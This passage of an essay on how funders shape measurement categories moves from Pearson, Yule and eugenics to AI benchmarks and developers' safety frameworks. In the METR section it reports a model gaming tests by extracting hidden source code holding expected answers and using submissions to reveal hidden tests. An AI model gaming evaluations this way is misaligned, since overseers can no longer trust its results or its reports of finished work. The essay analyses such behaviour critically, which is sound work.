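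Pearson and Heron published a 173-page reply in 1913. MacTutor, an online archive of mathematicians' lives, quotes the statistician Maurice Kendall, who found it remarkable that the reply had "missed the point" at such length. Kendall was not a neutral judge, since he later co-wrote new editions of Yule's textbook.

### From eugenics to a coefficient

MacKenzie (1981) devoted a chapter of *Statistics in Britain 1865–1930*, "The Politics of the Contingency Table", to this dispute. His argument starts from eugenics. A policy on who has children will improve a population's intelligence or character only if people inherit those traits, and Pearson wanted to show that they inherit them as strongly as height. He could correlate the heights of parents and children in inches, but for mental traits he had only classes, such as teachers' ratings of their pupils. He therefore needed a measure for classes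 that he could compare with an ordinary correlation. Unlike Q, the tetrachoric was meant to allow this comparison. Yule had no such programme and could accept different coefficients for different purposes.

*Hereditary Genius*, a review of MacKenzie's book in the London Review of Books, quotes its claim that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". The claim covers Pearson, Francis Galton (who coined the word "eugenics") and the later statistician R. A. Fisher. MacKenzie also argued that eugenics expressed the interests of the professional middle class. The reviewer objected to this sort of background explanation, calling it empty to observe that family and early experience largely determine a person's intellectual motives. That objection does not address the more specific link between eugenics and the coefficient.

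There is good evidence that Pearson had the goal. The course slides *Week 04 Statistics and eugenics*, from uo-biostats, quote a 1912 lecture in which he said that demonstrating how Darwinism applies to human problems had long been "the raison d'etre of my statistical work". He was speaking in a eugenics lecture series, so he had reason to stress the connection. Evidence that he used the coefficient as MacKenzie describes comes from Yule, who complained that Pearson printed tetrachoric values in the same tables as ordinary correlations without warning readers of the difference.

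One of Yule's examples suggests that Pearson did not simply want high numbers. In a 1903 lecture on the inheritance of mental and moral traits, Pearson gave the correlation between brothers' eye colours as 0.54, close to the 0.52 of his earlier paper. But he had obtained the new figure by averaging the results from four divisions of the scale, and Yule estimated that the earlier method would have given 0.64. Someone trying to exaggerate heredity would have kept the higher figure. The averaging fits someone who either expected about 0.5 for every trait or had noticed that a single division gave unreliable results.

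Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, disputes the connection between Pearson's statistics and eugenics. She argues that Pearson chose his methods to suit the kind of data and used the tetrachoric correlation only for two traits that were recorded in classes but varied continuously. He considered it unsuitable for testing Mendel's theory of inheritance. His Eugenics Laboratory relied mainly on family trees and actuarial death rates.

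This weakens the claim that eugenics depended on one coefficient. But much of Magnello's evidence on the laboratory's methods comes from its journal, the *Annals of Eugenics*, which dates from the 1920s, long after the dispute with Yule. Someone still has to decide which traits are continuous underneath, which was what Pearson and Yule disagreed about. She gives vaccination as an example of a true yes-or-no trait, suitable for phi, although Pearson had used the tetrachoric coefficient for it in 1900.

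Pearson's choice also has a less political explanation. He had spent years developing the theory of correlation for normally distributed quantities, and mathematicians tend to extend their powerful theories. He also applied the tetrachoric to the coat colours of horses and to treatment for diphtheria, neither of which bore directly on who should have children. Yule, meanwhile, used Q to study physical defects and "mental dullness" in schoolchildren, a subject close to eugenicists' concerns. Eugenics probably made the tetrachoric more attractive to Pearson, but he could have arrived at it through his mathematical work anyway.

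### Who paid for Pearson's laboratories

Pearson's eugenic goals are not evidence that a sponsor chose the tetrachoric coefficient. He might have pursued them with money from people who didn't care about eugenics, or served a funder's goals that he did not share. MacKenzie's explanation is mainly about Pearson and his social group, so a claim about funding would need separate evidence.

Pearson's funding came from several sources. The Drapers' Company, a City of London guild that had become largely charitable, supported his Biometric Laboratory. He published two papers on measuring association between classes in a series that bears the company's name, *On the Theory of Contingency* in 1904 and *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates* in 1912. Galton had set up a separate office for eugenics, and in late 1906 he asked Pearson to take it over. Pearson hesitated, telling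 Galton he did not want to seem to be "carrying all things into the biometric vortex", but took charge in February 1907.

Magnello reports that Galton's will, made in 1908, left the remainder of his estate to endow a professorship of eugenics. In 1909 Galton added a request that the university offer it to Pearson first, on terms that left him free to continue the Biometric Laboratory. Pearson learned of this only after Galton died in January 1911. Galton did not allow the university to spend the £30,000 bequest on a building, and Sir Herbert Bartlett paid for one instead. The Biometric and Eugenics Laboratories shared a floor in Pearson's plans but kept separate funding.

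A funder with a clear interest in eugenics paid for part of Pearson's work. But none of the letters Magnello quotes shows Galton or the Drapers' Company asking for a particular measure of association, and Pearson had published the tetrachoric coefficient in 1900, before Galton asked him to run the office. Galton did contribute to that paper, because its eye-colour data came from his family records. His money may also have helped the measure spread by paying people who used it.

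### Can anyone show that an interest caused a choice?

MacKenzie first set out his argument in a 1978 article. Steve Woolgar criticised this style of explanation in *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science* (1981). An analyst cannot observe an interest directly and has to infer it from what people write and do. That evidence includes the scientific choices that the interest is supposed to explain, so the explanation risks being circular. Woolgar wanted sociologists to study how people attribute interests to one another, instead of treating interests as established facts.

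The argument might be circular here. If Pearson had chosen Q, a critic could have said that a eugenicist naturally prefers Q because it makes heredity look stronger, giving 0.71 for the invented table where the tetrachoric gives only 0.61. If eugenics can explain either choice equally well, it doesn't explain why Pearson chose the tetrachoric.

MacKenzie and the sociologist Barry Barnes replied in the same journal that year. MacKenzie argued that interest explanations are ordinary historical claims. They can be wrong, but evidence can support them without a general law linking interests to beliefs. In Pearson's case, some evidence comes from outside his statistics, because he was writing about socialism and natural selection in the 1890s, before he devised the coefficient. Barnes argued that what people already know never fully determines what they do next. Two statisticians with similar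 training can extend the same theory in different directions, so a historian has to ask why each went the way he did. Their goals are an obvious place to look for the answer, which a study of how people talk about interests doesn't provide.

These replies deal with the circularity, but not with the harder problem of causation. Pearson's essays show that he had the goal before he made the choice, but not that he would have chosen differently without it, especially since his mathematical habits favored the same choice.

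Explanations based on interests also tend to assume that a sponsor arrives with fixed aims, which the expert either serves or resists. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, questions this separation of aims from expertise. She argues that people produce knowledge and social order together, a process she calls co-production, so neither is simply the cause of the other. Government surveys of unemployment, for example, depend on ministries that want such figures, and the figures help to define what those ministries are responsible for.

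Galton and Pearson influenced each other so much that it eventually becomes difficult to say whose plan either man was carrying out. Galton had collected the histories of talented families long before he hired Pearson, who took up family trees in the Eugenics Laboratory. Pearson then proposed publishing a large collection of them, the *Treasury of Human Inheritance*, and Galton agreed, though the idea was not his. In his will, Galton asked for his laboratory to be associated, if possible, with Pearson's other one, because he thought eugenics needed measurement to become a science.

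Two people who work together for years will always influence each other somewhat, so calling a category co-produced can become an excuse for not deciding who shaped it. Dates and letters can still show who contributed what. Pearson, for example, proposed the *Treasury*, while Galton wrote the terms of the will.

### Four checks

The dispute suggests four ways to test a claim that a sponsor fixed a category. Each test leaves open an alternative explanation that another test may rule out.

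| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compare different sponsors measuring the same thing | That the choice varies with the sponsor | Whether sponsors changed experts' minds or hired people who already agreed; whether all the sponsors share a bias |
| Compare the category before and after a change of sponsor | Whether it existed before the money, or changed once the money arrived | Whether something else changed at the same time; whether experts adapted in advance to win the money |
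| Recompute the result under other defensible definitions | How much the choice affects the result | Why anybody made the choice |
| Trace in documents who proposed the definition and who could refuse it | Who acted, and sometimes for what stated purpose | Influence that nobody recorded or needed to exert |

Comparing sponsors works best when they have opposite interests in the same object, like the drug companies whose trials each favoured their own product. The dispute between Pearson and Yule doesn't provide such a comparison, because they were rival researchers and their disagreement doesn't show what their funders wanted. If sponsors with opposed interests agree on a category, that is evidence that the subject matter fixed it. Agreement among tobacco companies on how a test should puff a cigarette is much weaker evidence, because the companies had similar interests in the result.

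The before-and-after check provides evidence against the simple explanation that Galton's funding produced the tetrachoric coefficient, because Pearson introduced the measure before Galton offered the laboratory or left his bequest. The check cannot rule out that Pearson already had Galton's approval in mind. A sponsor can also change its purpose without being replaced, as the US government did between the Depression and the Second World War, so an investigator should look for changes of purpose as well as changes of sponsor.

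Recomputation often takes the least work of the four checks, and Yule used it many times. He compared two measures, Q and phi, on smallpox figures from Sheffield, Leicester and two London hospitals. The link between vaccination and recovery was 0.90 in Sheffield, 0.86 in Leicester and 0.80 in London by Q, and 0.48, 0.23 and 0.41 by phi. Switching to phi moved Leicester from second place to last. Leicester's epidemic was mild, and even among the unvaccinated 88% recovered, so vaccination could make only a small difference to the number of survivors.

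A sponsor's preference for one measure would have little effect on a conclusion that largely holds under other measures. Yule found that defects in schoolchildren went together more closely in girls than in boys, and Heron blamed this finding on Yule's choice of coefficient. Yule then recalculated 12 comparisons from his data. Girls had the higher value in all 12 with Q, in 11 with the tetrachoric coefficient and in nine with phi.

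An investigator needs the original data to test other category boundaries. Yule could move Pearson's line between light and dark eyes only because Pearson had published all eight shades. He could not have found the problem from a table with just four counts. The result also depends on which alternatives count as defensible. A determined critic can usually find a definition that reverses a finding, so it helps to list the alternatives before calculating anything.

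Documents can show whether a researcher could have refused a sponsor's definition, which the other checks miss. After a year in charge of the Eugenics Laboratory, Pearson told Galton that he was ready to hand it over, and that if eugenics and even biometry closed down, he would turn to astronomy. He had a university chair and another funder, so he could have rejected a definition that Galton wanted. His junior staff were in a weaker position. When Heron attacked Yule's coefficients, Galton was already dead, and Heron probably needed to please Pearson more than the Drapers' Company.

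The documents fit a claim about Pearson's own goals better than one about his funders, but the fact that they don't mention coefficients doesn't prove that the funders had no influence. Galton didn't need to instruct Pearson, who already shared his aims. He could influence the research by choosing Pearson and paying for more of his work. To detect that kind of influence, an investigator would have to find out whom else Galton considered and what methods they used.

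### The critics have funders too

Bloor's symmetry principle applies to critics of a sponsor's category as well as to the sponsor. In the 1890s, a campaigner for compulsory vaccination would have preferred the coefficient of 0.86 for Leicester, and an opponent the 0.23. Each could have accused the other of choosing a coefficient to suit a cause. Yule had a good reason to use Q, but a campaigner who adopted it for its high values would have had a bad reason for reporting the same number.

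Alternative categories also have sponsors. The French unions that published their own price index had wage claims to support, just as the government had a budget to protect. An investigator who searches the ministry's archive for motives should also search the unions' archives, and recalculate each index with the other's basket. Historians have sponsors too. Magnello worked at the Wellcome Institute for the History of Medicine, part of a charity that a drug manufacturer endowed. A critic who raised this against her account of Pearson would have to show that Wellcome influenced her questions or her choice of evidence.

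*The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, claims that eugenics had a "heavy, mostly invisible" influence on the philosophy and core techniques of statistics. Some of that influence is easy to document for Pearson himself. But a mostly invisible influence is hard to disprove, so Pearson's critics need the same kind of evidence for it that Yule required for Pearson's hidden quantities.

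## Who pays for AI benchmarks and who decides how they are scored

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers give to different AI models to compare their results. Most benchmarks derive from the common task method of the DARPA language contests. Developers quote the scores when they launch a model, and customers and journalists use them to judge which developers are ahead. Some developers also pay for benchmarks that test their own models. Most of the people involved can still explain their decisions, so the four checks are easier to apply here than to Pearson's laboratory.

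### The parts of a benchmark

| Part | What somebody decides | Who may pay for it or control it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which problems to include and what counts as a correct answer | A university, foundation or AI developer that commissions them |
| Harness | Which tools the model has, what it remembers and how many attempts it gets | The benchmark's organisers, or a developer testing its own model |
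| Scoring rule | How to turn attempts into a number, and what to do about cheating | Usually the organisers, though anyone who reruns the test can change it |
| Reporting | Which models, settings and attempts to publish | The organisers on a public leaderboard, or the developer in a launch announcement |

Design authority is the power to choose a test's tasks, categories, metrics and scoring rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the money, computing, data and model access the test depends on. A developer can have one without the other. For example, a developer that lets an outside group test an unreleased model controls access to the model but may have no say over the questions.

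### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist hours or days. Our World in Data describes 300 problems in the first three tiers of difficulty and 50 harder ones in a fourth. Only 12 problems are public. A model can run Python code while it works. It gets one point for each correct final answer and none otherwise.

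OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark developed by Epoch AI. According to Epoch's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, so OpenAI's competitors can be evaluated on a test for which OpenAI has most of the answers. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

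Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. The version of Epoch's paper dated 20 December thanks OpenAI for its support, as the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce pointed out. Epoch first explained in January, after complaints, who owned the problems and who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch admits its agreement allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and promises to tell future contributors before they start.

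By then OpenAI, which had paid for the tasks, had claimed a score of about 25% for o3. The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that OpenAI had the dataset and had tested o3 itself. Epoch had not yet verified the claim.

### Leaked answers and chosen questions

Most of the complaints were about leaked answers. A company that has the solutions could train a model on them, and the model would then score well without being better at mathematics. OpenAI had this opportunity, but there is no public evidence that it took it. In the discussion thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's representative said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. One reader told Epoch to get that in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had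 not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

The 50 held-out problems were supposed to make such assurances unnecessary, but in January 2025 Epoch was still preparing them. They are also a fairly weak safeguard. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone could put its score on 50 equally hard problems between about 13% and 37%. A drop to 20% on the held-out set could therefore be chance, though a drop to 5% would be suspicious. OpenAI would also have the questions, and Epoch described nothing that would stop it from asking its own mathematicians to solve them.

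A different concern is that OpenAI influenced what the benchmark counts as mathematical ability. Testing models on held-out problems cannot reveal this, because those problems were written to the same brief as the others. There is little public evidence of such influence. Epoch says that OpenAI supplied "technical expertise" as well as money, but does not explain what that expertise involved. It also says that OpenAI commissioned a further set of harder problems. Harder problems are useful to a company whose models keep improving, but also to anyone else who wants to tell strong models apart.

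The scoring rule probably narrows what the benchmark measures more than the difficulty of the problems does. Because a program has to check the final answer, the benchmark favours problems with a definite answer over proofs, which make up much of what research mathematicians produce. Automatic checking is easy and consistent whoever funds the benchmark, so the rule alone is not evidence of OpenAI's influence. The investor Nat Friedman had funded an earlier pilot. If it used the same kinds of problem and the same scoring, OpenAI's money did not introduce them.

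### Chatbot Arena and its private tests

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has no fixed set of tasks. Visitors type whatever request they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method for estimating the strength of players from who beats whom. On the usual version of the scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

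P = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before launching Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

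Picking the best of several scores gives a company an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten identical versions and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above the true score. With a standard deviation of 65 points, the gain would be about 100. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

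Arena, as the organisation behind the site is now called, replied that these gains came from a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It put the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as people voted on the released model. The arithmetic supports Arena's objection to the 100-point figure, but the advantage remains in the first days after a launch, when a ranking gets the most attention.

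Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic by submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the gap was statistical noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

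Arena argued that any lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This defence is reasonable if the site is meant to measure what its visitors prefer, but weaker if customers read the ranking as a guide to accuracy or general ability, because companies also learn from private tests how to please the visitors.

The two sides disagreed about whether all providers had the same opportunity to test models privately. Arena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the system had room for. Singh and colleagues inferred from the pattern of private tests that only some providers knew this. Arena did not dispute the count of 27 private versions for Meta. It promised to state the rule explicitly. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel,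 Arena would also mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

Companies whose models appear on the site can also collect the requests that visitors type, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena complained that the paper had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about whether open-weight models count as open. Singh and colleagues' figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

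The researchers tested how useful the data were by training a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that the data help with Arena-style requests, but not how many places a company would gain on the leaderboard.

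Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than expected. Their stake is a reason to check their numbers, which Arena did publicly in its reply.

### Who pays for the Arena now

The site has since become a large business that sells evaluations to companies it ranks. In January 2026 its customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). In October, new investment valued the company at $3.1 billion, and its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

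These payments cannot explain what Singh and colleagues found, because Arena launched its commercial service in September 2025, five months after their data end. Since then, the payments have given the company a reason to keep large developers happy. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes the company as saying that the world needs a neutral third party to measure AI safety and that Arena is taking on that role. Arena had just added a ranking for alignment, which covers problems such as unauthorised actions and lying about finished work. Models from OpenAI, one of Arena's customers, led the preliminary results.

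That could simply mean that OpenAI's models did best. A fair test would compare how customers and other developers fared before and after September 2025, but an outsider would need the customer list and the rules for choosing which models visitors see. Visitors' votes decide individual contests, but the company decides how often each model appears and which kinds of misbehaviour to count, and those choices could introduce bias without anyone altering a vote.

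### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses a plain harness so that every developer's model is tested under the same conditions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* criticised this harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3%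 to 38.3%.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways and published both results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for the model. The second run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and old material summarised |
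|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, tested by OpenAI | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, tested by ARC Prize | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness.

OpenAI argued that a test should match the way customers use the model. ARC Prize used its standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and said that a future human-level AI should be able to manage under them anyway. Both positions rest on judgments of similarity like those in the missile tests. The human players had no notepad, but they presumably remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the adapter is closer to their situation in that respect. But companies are harder to compare when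 each uses memory features of its own design, much as drugs are harder to compare when each company picks its own dose.

OpenAI put its case to ARC Prize in public. ARC Prize began reporting the second score after OpenAI's post but did not give the post as its reason, so the order of events is the only sign of influence. OpenAI controlled its own announcement, and its launch page leads with the 99.9%. The press then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had made this comparison. Under the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

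### What to do with runs in which the model cheated

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by recording how long skilled people take to do it.

METR (2026) had trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored runs with cheating.

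| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the tester excludes the cheating runs. Excluding them resembles the "observed cases" analysis in drug trials, which ignores patients who drop out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

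METR's standard rule is suited to measuring whether the model can do the work as instructed. Counting cheating as success better measures whether it can get a passing result by any means, which also matters to people who worry about misuse of a test. But neither rule solves the shortage of hard tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can change the estimate substantially.

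METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on the general trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's authority over infrastructure mattered here because METR was using OpenAI's own results to fill a gap in its measurements, but the choice between the three scoring rules was METR's.

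ARC Prize and METR both published the alternative figures, so readers can see how much the choice of harness or scoring rule matters without obtaining the data and recalculating. If either had published only one figure, outsiders would have found the choice much harder to notice.

### A developer that sets a standard and withdraws it

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair faults in real software, using tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model is given a description of a problem and the code from that time, and it succeeds if its repair passes the tests that programmers wrote for the original fix. Some of these tests rejected good repairs. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Other developers soon used it as a standard measure when launching their own models.

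OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

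The 59.4% is a share of the hard tasks only, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%, only about three points above the best published score of 80.9%.

Starting from tasks that a model fails tends to reveal tests that are too strict, which lower a developer's score, and to miss tests that are too lenient, which raise it. But OpenAI also published evidence that undermined high scores, including its own. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions, evidently because these were in their training data.

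OpenAI told other developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but within months it had to withdraw that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The top score had meanwhile reached 80.3%. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. This fits the reviewers' finding that some tests accepted incomplete repairs.

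A developer that can persuade others to drop a test could do so when a rival takes the lead. The audits can be explained without that motive, since OpenAI gave examples that anyone can look up and retracted its own recommendation, which was presumably uncomfortable. But OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and it chose when to investigate them and what to recommend next. Comparing the dates of the audits with the rankings at the time would help show whether a rival's lead influenced its timing.

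Public tasks make this sort of scrutiny possible, but models can also train on them. FrontierMath keeps most of its problems secret, which protects the answers but means that OpenAI can examine those problems for mistakes and outsiders can't.

### How much of the criticism is about sponsors

Many of the faults that critics find in benchmarks would occur no matter who paid for them. The 2025 review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* covers about a hundred critical papers and lists biased datasets, poor documentation, contamination and results that don't separate a real difference from chance. It also lists misaligned incentives and gaming, which have more to do with sponsors and developers. The faulty tests in SWE-bench would have been a problem under any sponsor, because the benchmark collected tests that programmers had written to check one particular repair.

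Disputes over a developer's own test results are harder to judge. The computer scientist Reiter (2025) reports that an outside researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter accused the company of gaming the benchmark, but allowed that its changes "could perhaps be justified". Later, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reported that the Center for AI Safety had reproduced OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4 when it used OpenAI's own coding agent as the harness. This shows that a developer's score can be accurate for the harness it used, but not that the harness was a fair choice for comparing companies.

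None of these works measures a funding effect like the one Cochrane and Oostrom estimated for medicine. A study that did so would have to compare many scores that developers reported for their own models with outsiders' scores for the same models on the same tasks. Running each model in both the developer's harness and a common one would show how much of any gap came from the harness. The comparison would still miss a sponsor's influence on which tasks existed.

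Fixing poor validity may also increase developers' influence. OpenAI now recommends that experts write new tasks privately, and admits that this takes a lot of resources. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before reaching its agreement with OpenAI. If good benchmarks become too expensive for universities and small institutes, the companies with the most money to commission them will often be the developers whose models are being tested.

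## Who defines a dangerous AI capability

AI developers also use test results to decide how much protection a model needs before they use or release it. The largest developers publish their rules for this in safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each case, the company that builds the model also decides which capabilities count as dangerous, chooses most of the tests and interprets the results. The Army engineers, by contrast, had to apply a ratio that Congress had written into law.

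### From a risk to a required response

A developer begins with a risk category, such as help with biological weapons. It then sets a threshold, chooses an evaluation that should detect whether a model has reached it, and commits to a response, such as stronger filters or better protection against theft of the model.

Suppose a company decides to call a model dangerous if it gives beginners "substantial" help with growing a virus. The company asks 100 beginners to grow a harmless virus. Ten of the 50 who can use only the internet succeed, compared with 16 of the 50 who also have the model. The model has raised the success rate from 20% to 32%. If "substantial" means an increase of at least ten percentage points, the model has crossed the threshold and the company must respond. If it means a doubling, the company can release the model as it is. Repeating the experiment would not settle which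 meaning is right.

Companies also decide which risks their frameworks cover. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, saying it would deal with the problem through its rules on how models behave and how customers use them. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. These decisions probably didn't reflect opposite changes in how persuasive the two companies' models were. After the changes, an alarming result on a persuasion test could trigger a response under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

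### How much faster is too fast

All three frameworks cover AI that speeds up AI research, because new capabilities could then arrive faster than companies and governments can prepare for them. The versions below define this risk quite differently.

| Developer and version | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning two years of progress in one | The average for 2018–2024 |
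| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |

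A company whose rate of progress had exactly doubled would reach Anthropic's threshold, if the baseline were the same. It would fall far short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" level, but might already have reached "High", which depends on how useful the model is to researchers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the September wording leaves the company to judge what counts as "substantially".

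These differences are consistent with the weak claim that sponsors influence categories, but they don't show that any company picked its number for convenience. Nobody knows how fast AI research has to go before it becomes dangerous, so experts with no stake would probably disagree about the number too.

### Anthropic's definition of acceleration

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model would reach a single threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause the "dramatic acceleration" in the table. Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a company uses four times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit three times as productive, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

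Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year on average from early 2018 to early 2024. Two years of growth at that rate is a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35). Anthropic rounded this to a thousandfold and made its test whether that much growth happened in one year. In March 2025 it split the two abilities into separate levels, with stricter security for the second. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and began to publish periodic risk reports, in which it argues how large each risk is. Anthropic kept the factor of two, meaning two years of growth in one, through these revisions and still used it as the test in the August 2026 report.

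The 2024 definition was less precise than its numerical test made it seem. A model had to "cause" the acceleration, but the test counted growth from any source, including a larger budget for chips. The test also referred to the world's most capable model, which might belong to a competitor. Neither problem mattered much while progress was far below the threshold.

### A reviewer rejects the argument

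In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company shared non-public material with METR, the non-profit that estimates models' time horizons, so that METR could review this argument.

In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had addressed full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

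A small survey can miss a minority view. Suppose 20 employees answer and none of them thinks the model could replace a researcher. As many as 14% of a much larger staff might still think so. Counting one blank answer as a "no" would hardly change that figure, but it would suggest that nobody had checked the analysis carefully.

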